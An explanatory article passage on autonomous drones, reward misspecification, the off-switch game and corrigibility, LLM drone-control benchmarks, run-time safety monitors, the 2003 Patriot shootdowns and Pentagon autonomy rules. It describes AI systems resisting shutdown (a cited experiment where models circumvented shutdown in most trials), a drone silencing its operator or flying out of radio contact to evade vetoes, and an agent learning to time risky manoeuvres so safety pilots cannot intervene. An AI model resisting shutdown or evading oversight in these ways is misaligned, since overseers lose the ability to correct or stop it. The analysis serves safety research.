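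The fault in this design is a *misspecified reward*, one that rewards something other than what the designers want. They want the drone to destroy the sites that the operator approves, but it earns points for destroying any site. Deducting points for striking a vetoed site would not solve the problem, because the operator's vetoes can't reach the drone once it has destroyed the tower.

A better scheme would award points only for sites that the operator has expressly approved. The drone would then earn nothing by silencing the operator at the start, so the designers would not need to list forbidden ways of doing it. But the drone would still earn 100 points if the operator approved all ten sites, so if its software influenced what the operator saw, training could favour making doubtful sites look convincing.

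The War Zone asks why the drone would merely lose points for attacking friendly forces when engineers could have blocked such attacks. They could, for example, build a weapon that cannot fire without an approval signal. Hamilton's story is also inconsistent. If the operator gave the final permission for each strike, killing the operator would have stopped the strikes, so the attack would help the drone only if it was allowed to strike when it received no reply.

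Reinforcement learning could produce this behaviour without the drone understanding what an operator is. If an untrained policy happened to hit the tower, it would collect more points afterwards, so training would make that shot more likely. But this could happen only if someone had programmed the simulator so that the drone could hit the tower and doing so stopped the vetoes.

In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre says that surprises in reinforcement learning rarely involve an agent with some higher understanding turning on its controller. More often, the agent has followed its instructions too literally or found a loophole in its reward. He mentions a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. The head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials came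 from a similar gap in the scoring.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. He was confident that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught such a fault. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, said the thought experiment should increase confidence that the department can use AI safely. The thought experiment shows that someone had foreseen this particular fault, but it provides no evidence that reviewers would find a less obvious one in a trained system.

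### The off-switch game

The drone in the example treats a veto as an obstacle because its points don't depend on what the operator wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a robot with a different goal. It tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative, and it has three options:

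- It can act at once without giving the human a chance to stop it, which is worth *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. On average, the robot's options are therefore worth

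- acting at once: E[ *U* ]
- waiting: E[ max(*U*, 0) ]
- switching off: 0

where E stands for the expected value, given the robot's uncertainty. Waiting is never worse than the other two, because the human removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate leaves some chance that *U* is positive and some chance that it is negative.

This reverses the result for the missile sites. Suppose the drone estimates a 60% chance that destroying a site is worth 10 to the operator and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, perhaps because the site is next to a hospital. Striking at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and waiting for the operator is worth 6. Over ten sites, ignoring the operator is worth 20 and deferring is worth 60. Silencing the operator now lowers the expected value by 40 instead of raising it by 40, because the drone would lose information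 about which sites the operator wants destroyed.

Waiting is better only if the human's choice carries information about whether the strike is good. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would be no better than the best of the other options. The benefit shrinks as the drone becomes more certain. If it were 99% sure that a strike was good, waiting would be worth 9.9 and striking 9.8. If it were completely certain, it would gain nothing by waiting.

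#### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators make mistakes, which weakens the case for deferring to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

The missile example gives a simple rule for when deferring pays. Suppose the drone estimates a probability *p* that a strike is good, and the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either direction. Striking at once is then worth 10 × (2*p* − 1), and waiting is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*). Waiting is better if

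*e* < 1 − *p*

The drone should defer to the operator instead of striking at once only if the operator is wrong less often than the drone would be. If the drone is 60% sure that striking is right, it should consult an operator who errs in less than 40% of cases. If it is 95% sure, the operator's error rate must be below 5%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

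*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a similar finding from earlier work, that a robot acting on a good estimate of people's preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every order. This may be welcome in a household robot, but in an armed drone it is an argument for letting the software override the operator whenever its confidence is high, and a badly trained network can be highly confident and wrong.

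Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is ineffective. They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can get information only from the human. If it could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information, then decide for itself.

The game also leaves out the risk of losing the target by waiting, a serious omission for fast aircraft. Suppose a target may escape while the drone waits for an answer from an operator who never errs. If the software estimates a 60% chance that a strike is correct, waiting is still better unless the chance of escape exceeds two thirds. At 95%, striking at once is better if the chance of escape is just over 5% or higher. The reason to defer is therefore weakest in fast engagements where the software's confidence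 is high.

### When the estimate of the operator's wishes is wrong

The off-switch result also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building such a robot "a difficult open problem". Even if designers built one, an error in how the robot represents human preferences could remove its reason to obey.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) demonstrates this with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human can tell which case applies. The robot's software has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

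A robot without the error learns from the human's instructions. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 and that shutting down is worth 0, so it carries on even when the human orders it to shut down. Under its model, humans nearly always choose well and shutting down is never a good choice, so the order can only be a random slip. The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. The human can gain at most 2, so the human is better off without the robot.

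Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-wired shutdown.** The robot must shut down when ordered to, whatever it calculates. This works, and the human can now expect an average gain of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the order takes effect, the faulty version does so. Destroying the communication tower is the same move.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Even a robot without the error now shuts down, so it is useless.
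- **A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned.** This is meant to make the robot indifferent to shutdown. It works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

In the off-switch game, the robot's obedience depends on its entire model of human preferences being right. Carey argues that designers should instead look for systems that obey a shutdown order as long as one small, verified module works correctly. Some aircraft already follow much the same principle, with a simple safety monitor that can take over from the software flying them.

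Another approach is to stop trading safety against points. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee every criterion for accepting human correction in a class of problems where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes ranking several separate rewards instead. A drone designed this way would first compare its options by whether the operator could still veto a strike, and would count points only among options that tied. It would then choose obeying for 60 points over silencing the operator for 100, or even 1,000. The designers would still need a correct measure of whether the operator can veto. A measure that checked only whether the tower was standing would miss the drone that flew behind a hill.

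### Why racing policies cannot act this way

The reasoning in Hamilton's story applies only to a drone whose training includes an operator. None of the racing policies described earlier was trained with one. Their inputs cover the drone's own motion, the gates and in some cases rival drones, but not an operator, a radio link or a veto.

Their training did not include an operator either. The simulators contained only a track and drones, and the rewards depended only on how the drones flew. A simulated flight could end in a crash, but no person ever switched the drone off. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that earned reward in training, and these networks were never rewarded for silencing an operator. They also do not keep learning during a race.

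Someone beside the track can therefore switch off a racing drone with no risk that its policy will resist, but the drone could still hit them by accident.

Engineers could accidentally introduce an operator into training. The X-62A fighter jet, for example, carried safety pilots who could disengage the learned agent. Suppose engineers retrained such an agent on recordings of its flights, and a flight that a pilot cut short earned fewer points. The agent could then learn to avoid whatever made pilots intervene. It might do this by flying more safely, or by saving its riskiest manoeuvres for moments when a pilot had too little time to react. Nothing published about the X-62A suggests that this happened. Engineers have known about the problem and partial remedies since at least 2018, when the *AGI Safety Literature Review* described versions of common training algorithms that do not learn to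 prevent interruptions.

### General-purpose models as drone pilots

Unlike a racing policy, a large language model has learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it about people, orders and weapons. Multimodal models also accept images, so they can take a drone's camera picture along with an instruction in plain words. *α³-SecBench* (2026) describes a test in which a language model flies a simulated drone while talking with a human operator, whose messages become part of the model's input.

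Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, tested how well ten such models fly. At each step, the model received the latest camera image and an instruction such as "go to the black chair", and chose whether to fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it had arrived. A simple program converted the choice into flight commands. Some targets moved, and some were out of view at the start. A flight counted as a success only if the model declared its arrival when it was near the target and had it in view.

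The table shows five of the models. The simulated results come from 160 flights per model, and the real-world results come from 20 flights per model with a small commercial quadcopter.

| Model | Time per decision | Success in simulation | Success on a real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 55% | not flown |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 46% | 30% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, retrained for drones | 0.6 s | 31% | 55% |
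| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 21% | 10% |

The delays make these models too slow to race drones. At MonoRace's top speed of 28 m/s, a drone would fly 98 metres in the time Gemini takes to make one decision, further than a lap of Swift's course. The simulated drones flew at no more than 1.2 m/s, and the outdoor moving targets travelled at 0.3 m/s. In real flights, where the video and radio links added more delay, Gemini failed in all ten attempts to reach a moving target. The retrained Cosmos model, which is much smaller and faster, succeeded in five of ten. Overall, Cosmos succeeded 11 times and Gemini 9, too small a difference to show which is the better pilot.

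Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63% of its simulated flights but succeeded in only 21%, mostly because it did not declare its arrival as instructed. Park and colleagues found that models that did well on a separate test of following standing instructions were much more likely to make this declaration. A model that neglects an instruction to report its arrival might also neglect one to wait for approval. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, since its flights do not include an operator who cancels an order halfway.

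Other tests found large weaknesses too. *HUGE-Bench* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports significant gaps in how well models complete complex drone tasks and avoid collisions. In *MM-UAVBench* (2025), a set of questions about images and video from drones, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 55%, compared with 80% for humans. On questions about intent, the model scored 50% and humans 89%. The gap on intent is relevant because a drone would have to predict what its supervisor was about to do in order to outwit them. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap may have narrowed.

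### A slow planner and a fast policy

Engineers can pair a slow general model with a fast policy that has no information about people, so that the model decides where to go and the policy flies there. Park and colleagues tested a similar division of labour with four simulated drones. In one arrangement, a single model controlled all four directly. In the other, it acted as a commander that wrote an order for each drone, and a separate model flew each one.

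Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of these tasks when it flew the drones itself and in 93% as commander. All nine models that had not been retrained for drones did better as commanders. One reason was that the drones no longer had to wait for one model to work out every movement. The pilots in this test were still slow, at about two seconds per decision. None of these tests paired a commander with a policy as fast as a racing drone's, but a commander could in principle send its orders to one.

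This combination would have many of the abilities that Hamilton's scenario requires and the racing policies lack. The planner could receive the operator's orders, work out that the operator might veto a strike, and choose a route that took the drone out of radio contact. The fast policy would fly that route as it would any other. The planner would still need a reason to evade the veto, though, and there is little evidence about how often a planner would do so.

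*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the arguments that AI systems will resist being switched off. A common one is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these may outweigh the advantage of continuing to run. In Hamilton's story, the drone's only goal was to earn points, so attacking its operator clearly served that goal. Developers also train general-purpose models to follow instructions and avoid harm, so the same reasoning may not apply to them.

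In the main experiment that Thorstad examines, researchers asked thirteen language models to solve a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence of a general tendency to resist shutdown, because it used a single task in which nothing important was at stake and one model accounted for most of the remaining resistance.

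That is a fair reading, but the results also show that some models will work around a shutdown to finish a task if their instructions leave room for it. A drone's planner would often have to act on brief, ambiguous orders. In 2026, software agents also went beyond what their developers had authorised, so written instructions alone are not a dependable limit.

A safety monitor that checks only speed, height and distance from obstacles would not detect a planner evading its operator, because flying behind a hill can be safe. It would be better to check the planner's orders, which in Park and colleagues' system are written in plain language. In the hardest task, the drones had to find three numbers and fly down the corridor marked with their sum. The researchers could tell from the orders whether a commander had worked out the sum, and found that the weaker commanders often reached the right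 corridor by chance. A supervisor could check orders the same way before the drone carries them out, provided there is time to read them and they state the real reason for a route.

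## Keeping a fast autonomous aircraft within safe limits

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when its pilot is about to hit the ground and flies it out of the dive. "Auto GCAS saves lives," Tucker Hamilton says in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. He said this several years before he told his story of the drone that attacked its operator. Engineers are now adapting the design to aircraft flown by neural networks. It suits limits that software can calculate, such as a minimum height, but it cannot check whether a target is the right one.

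### How Auto GCAS works

Many F-16 pilots have died by flying an undamaged jet into the ground. A hard turn can make a pilot faint or lose track of which way is up, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching. According to Air Force figures cited by Lockheed Martin, such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, so the software has to steer the jet away from the ground itself.

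Auto GCAS uses the jet's position, a digital terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path the jet would follow if it rolled its wings level and then pulled up at 5 g. The pilot keeps control while that path clears the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the software carries out the manoeuvre, although the pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation shows how much height a jet needs to recover from a dive. Suppose the jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s (900 km/h) over flat ground, and takes one second to roll its wings level before pulling up at 5 g. It loses 125 metres during the roll. Gravity offsets about 1 g of the pull, leaving 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the flight path upwards. The jet follows a curve with a radius of *v*²/*a*, about 1,600 metres, and loses another 215 metres before it is flying level. The recovery must begin at least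 340 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive, it must begin at about 1,000 metres.

Starting the recovery earlier would add clearance, but it would also interrupt pilots who were about to pull up themselves. These nuisance activations could spoil an attack, and a pilot who experienced many of them would probably start to override the system. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says Auto GCAS should activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. The software therefore waits until the last moment, by which time a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. Because waiting reduces the margin, an error in the map or the performance model can use up most of what remains.

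Lockheed Martin credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes in the F-16. Both counts are probably several years old, so the total may now be higher. Both organisations helped develop the system, but some of the rescues are hard to dispute. A student pilot in Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and the software had begun to roll the jet upright by the time he came round and pulled harder himself. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of the first installations in September 2014. Two other pilots died in separate crashes late that year, when the Air Force had only just begun to install it.

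The F-35 has had the system since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of jet. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel would soon install it on its F-16s.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which software checks an aircraft's behaviour during flight. The design has four parts:

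- an untrusted controller, which flies the aircraft most of the time (the pilot, in an F-16, or a neural network in an autonomous drone)
- a monitor, which predicts whether the aircraft can still avoid an accident
- a backup manoeuvre, simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over and when it hands control back.

The aircraft's safety then depends on the monitor, the backup and the rule, which engineers can test far more completely than a neural network. They can also retrain the network without repeating those tests. This would be useful in a programme like the X-62A's, where the team sometimes changed the agent within hours.

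The monitor can't simply check whether the aircraft is inside its limits at the moment. A jet 50 metres above the ground in a steep dive has not broken a minimum height of zero, but nothing can save it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore define safety by what the backup could still achieve. Their monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre over the next few seconds and calculates

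margin = min( smallest clearance during the manoeuvre, clearance of its end state )

The second term measures the margin by which the aircraft ends up within conditions that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as hovering well inside a fence. Without this term, the monitor might accept a manoeuvre that only postpones an accident.

Auto GCAS switches completely from the pilot to the backup. Singletary and colleagues mix the two instead:

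command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = exp(−β × margin)

If β is 1, the pilot has 95% of the control at a margin of 3 and about 10% at a margin of 0.1. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the team tested this on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had flown the dogfights, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of about 5,700 metres, a ceiling of 6,900 metres, a virtual fence and a maximum of 4 g. The jet stayed within the height limits and the fence, but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the model of its controls was too simple. It also bounced gently near the height limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The method is meant to supervise software too, but these flights didn't test it with a learned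 agent, which might push against a limit in ways a human pilot would not.

### The distance needed to stop

Singletary and colleagues also describe a quadrotor that stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence. That is about MonoRace's top speed. A drone flying straight at an obstacle can stop in time only if

*d* ≥ *v* × τ + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, τ the delay before braking begins and *a* the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance the drone covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. The table applies the formula to a drone flying at 28 m/s and braking at 40 m/s², which it can do while holding its height if its thrust is about 4.2 times its weight.

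| Who or what starts the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 0.02 s | 0.6 m | 9.8 m | 10 m |
| Racing pilot with a typical reaction delay | 0.22 s | 6.2 m | 9.8 m | 16 m |
| Supervisor with a stop button | 1 s | 28 m | 9.8 m | 38 m |
| Distracted supervisor | 3 s | 84 m | 9.8 m | 94 m |

The supervisors' delays are assumptions. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, decide that it is serious and find the button, so one second is probably optimistic. Even with a one-second delay, the drone needs 38 metres to stop, which is more than the length of the hall where Swift raced. Braking harder would help little, because the drone covers 28 of those metres before it starts to slow down. To stop within 10 metres with the same delay, the drone could fly no faster than 9 m/s.

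The monitor's 10-metre figure is also too low, because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake. If tilting takes 0.1 seconds, the monitor must allow 13 metres. The formula also assumes that the drone has already detected the obstacle. MonoRace's software detects gates, so the drone would need another sensor or detector to notice a person on the track.

A stop button may cut the motors without braking the drone. A drone flying level at 28 m/s, 2 metres above the ground, would then travel another 18 metres in the 0.64 seconds before it hit the ground, ignoring air resistance. A person with a stop button therefore cannot be the only safeguard against collisions at this speed. The button is still useful for problems that develop over many seconds, such as a drone heading towards the wrong area, as long as the radio link works.

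### What a safety filter costs

League play taught racing drones to avoid most collisions, but without any guarantee. A *safety filter* is a type of run-time assurance that checks each command and changes it as little as possible. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, added one to a drone that flies among obstacles. Its policy receives images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in view, and issues 100 commands a second. For the nearest visible point of an obstacle, the filter calculates

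*B* = (distance)² − (safe distance)²

and allows only accelerations that satisfy

*B*″ + α₁ × *B*′ + α₀ × *B* ≥ 0

where *B*′ is the rate at which *B* changes and *B*″ the rate at which *B*′ changes. Far from a tree, *B* is large and the drone can fly towards it freely. As *B* shrinks, the condition requires a slower approach. If the policy's command would break the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest acceleration that satisfies it. The calculation takes about 0.09 milliseconds, so it adds almost nothing to the delay.

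The team flew the policy with and without the filter in eight simulated courses, with 400 flights at each speed.

| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter | Average speed without | Average speed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.8% | 3.03 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 94.0% | 100% | 4.99 m/s | 4.90 m/s |
| 7 m/s | 52.3% | 75.0% | 6.99 m/s | 6.79 m/s |
| 9 m/s | 37.3% | 47.5% | 8.70 m/s | 9.00 m/s |

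At speeds up to 7 m/s, the filter slowed the drone by 1 to 3%, which is little compared with the gain in success. The filtered flights were faster at 9 m/s, but probably not because of the filter. The averages appear to cover only successful flights, so the filtered and unfiltered averages come from different sets of flights.

Zhang and colleagues write that the filter keeps commands within a "provably safe set", yet a quarter of the filtered flights failed at 7 m/s and more than half failed at 9 m/s. Some of these drones may have got stuck rather than crashed, which the researchers think is the more likely cause of failure at 3 m/s. But the proof depends on conditions that a real flight can break. The filter considers only obstacles visible to the camera. The published calculation sets no upper limit on acceleration, so at high speed it may require more braking than the motors can provide.

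The researchers then flew a real drone through a 15-metre indoor course with four layouts, ten times for each layout and speed. It completed all 40 flights at 3 m/s, 39 at 5 m/s and 37 at 7 m/s. It also flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 m/s. The team reports no real flights without the filter, so the estimate of how much the filter reduces performance comes only from the simulator. The fastest flights were at about a quarter of MonoRace's top speed, where the braking distance is about a sixteenth as long.

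#### Getting stuck and falling

A filter can also stop a drone from finishing its task. *Aero-VPA* (2026) compares the same 1,080 test missions with and without a filter, using six versions of a policy that flew at only about 1.2 m/s. The filter cut collisions from 769 to 306, but the number of missions that ran out of time rose from 27 to 184. Successful missions still tripled, from 161 to 503.

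Training with the filter in place can reduce this problem. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes a maze test in which a drone stopped before reaching its goal when engineers added the filter only after training. A drone trained with the filter kept enough forward acceleration to get through the bends. Even with untrained policies, filtered drones avoided the walls, but none reached the goal, so a low crash rate alone is weak evidence that a policy is good.

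*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a safety filter need not make a robot less competitive. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, so a policy trained with it can still learn any safe move that would improve the robot's result. In simulated games between four-legged robots, policies trained this way won more often than those from eight other methods.

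The proof assumes that both players restrict themselves to safe moves. An enemy aircraft might not, and a drone that always gives way to avoid a collision could be vulnerable to an opponent willing to crash. A developer of armed drones would then have a reason to weaken the filter.

A filter that enforces one limit can cause a different kind of accident. In tests reported in *Certify, Then Select* (2026), a filter kept a quadrotor out of every no-fly zone but crashed it in 56% of attempts. A quadrotor uses the same thrust to steer and to stay up, so a correction that keeps it out of a zone can disrupt the rest of the flight. A method that chose between several of the policy's own plans did better, because it could pick a route around the zone instead of altering the thrust at the last moment.

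### Wrong positions and wrong models

The monitor needs an accurate estimate of the aircraft's position. During MonoRace's accelerometer failures, a monitor that used the drone's own position estimate would have placed the drone at a safe distance from the gate and let it crash. Designers can give the monitor its own sensors, or add the largest likely position error to the stopping distance. With an error of up to 2 metres, the drone in the earlier example would need 12 metres of clearance instead of 10.

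A filter that allows for large errors can intervene too often. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests a filter meant to keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable, varying the size of the position error it assumes. At the most cautious setting, the filter overrode every decision the drones' learned policy made when the satellite signal was only slightly degraded. No setting noticeably reduced near-collisions. The filter either rarely acted or disrupted behaviour the policy had learned for keeping its distance.

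Human pilots also depend on knowing their height. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan lost a jet at night after a computer fault hid the pilot's flight path and altitude from him. The jet had no Auto GCAS, because fitting the system to older F-16s requires extensive rewiring and a new flight computer. Taiwan's air force then asked the United States to speed up installation. Auto GCAS might have helped, but only if the fault had left the system's own height and position data intact.

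The monitor's model of the aircraft can be wrong too. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested two filters on a simulated racing car. The first used a simplified model of the car's motion, and between 29 and 35% of its runs were unsafe. The second learned its model from data and, like Auto GCAS, treated a position as safe only if an emergency manoeuvre could still avoid the obstacle. Unsafe runs fell from 12 in 200 without this filter to none with it. With only 200 runs, the true rate could still be around 1%, which would be far too high for an aircraft flying near people.

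Small errors are normal even in successful flights. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew down a cluttered corridor at a commanded speed of 1 m/s and hovered when it reached a dead end. It slightly crossed the filter's calculated safety limit a few times, which the researchers attribute to modelling errors and changing sensor data. The crossings did no harm at 1 m/s because they had left enough room between that limit and the obstacles.

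### Why a monitor can't check a target

Software can calculate every limit discussed so far from the aircraft's position, its motion and a map. Engineers could restrict weapon use to a permitted zone, or enforce a minimum distance from a hospital, in the same way. But position, motion and a map don't show whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or food.

A second neural network could check the first one's choice of target, but it would be just as hard to verify, and if both were trained on similar images, they might make the same mistakes. Finding a safe fallback action is less of a problem for an attack drone, since it can usually hold its fire, but there is no reliable way to tell when it should.

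In air defence, holding fire can also be deadly, because an incoming missile may kill the people the system protects. Armies have therefore relied on human operators to catch the software's mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a highly automated air defence system that can fire on aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews failed to prevent it from shooting down two friendly jets. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a Patriot shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and killed both of its crew. Two days later, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had tracked it, and destroyed the radar without injuring anyone. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had mistaken the Tornado and the F/A-18 for enemy missiles, according to MIT Technology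 Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

Breaking Defense reports that two of 11 Patriot launches hit allied aircraft. When one of those aircraft, a Tornado, was approaching, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode. In this mode, the system fired on apparent threats unless a person stopped it, so an operator who hesitated or trusted the display allowed the shot.

Real threats were also rare among the aircraft overhead. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days, against nine missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter. Suppose the software detected every real missile and mistook just one flight in a thousand for one. It would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. Many of those flights were never near a Patriot battery,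 so the real numbers would have been lower, but a system that seems accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

In 2004 a team from the Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns and watched Patriot crews train and operate. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the general who requested the study was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, later wrote about a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation, where the system works well enough for people to stop checking it closely, but not well enough to be safe without their checks. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* adds that the design of a display can encourage even people as highly trained as pilots to trust automation too much.

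In an F-16 with Auto GCAS, the pilot flies and the software monitors for a rare danger, which it can do for years without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Patriot crews had the reverse role. They had to monitor the software for rare mistakes and quickly judge whether a track on a display was a missile or a friendly jet, relying largely on information from the same system. People are poorly suited to this task, however conscientious they are.

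After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, but Breaking Defense notes that the F/A-18 was shot down later. Requiring a person to make the decision did not correct the wrong identification they based it on.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the usual explanations of such accidents overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. Its cases include the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the ship's crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. This view is compatible with Hawley's, since both the software and the crew's role are decided long before an operator sits down at the display. Better training might have made the Patriot crews more sceptical, but they would also have needed a way to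 identify the approaching aircraft as friendly.

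## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons and drones

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department has had a policy on them, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. In November 2026, states meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to spend two more years developing an international agreement, but did not settle whether it would be binding. Both the directive and the Geneva talks concern who selects a target, not how fast a drone may fly. Separate laws cover civil drones and AI models, but they mostly do not cover the small neural networks that won the drone races.

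### What the Pentagon requires

The current version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The "appropriate" level can differ from one weapon to another.

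The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most drones with terminal guidance in Ukraine would be semi-autonomous by this definition, because the pilot marks the target, even though nobody can call off the attack once the radio link fails.

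Because the definition depends on intention, a weapon's classification can change without any change to its hardware or software. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A commander could make such a weapon autonomous by changing the orders for its use.

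#### Testing

The directive requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will

- work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures
- finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for new instructions
- give trained operators a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

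The first requirement is far stricter than the conditions of the races or the X-62A dogfights, and probably far stricter than those of the Ukrainian ministry's trial in September 2026.

Engineers must also retest a weapon after changing its software, to check that the changes have not weakened its safety features. The X-62A team could fly an updated agent within hours because a pilot and a safety monitor could take over. Each new version of an uncrewed weapon's software would need more testing before use.

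#### Senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

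Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

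The exemption for defending bases exists because incoming missiles may leave no time to approve each shot. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, the kind of system that shot down two friendly jets in 2003, appears to qualify because the crew can stop it and a crewed aircraft counts as an object. Exempt weapons must still meet testing and legal requirements.

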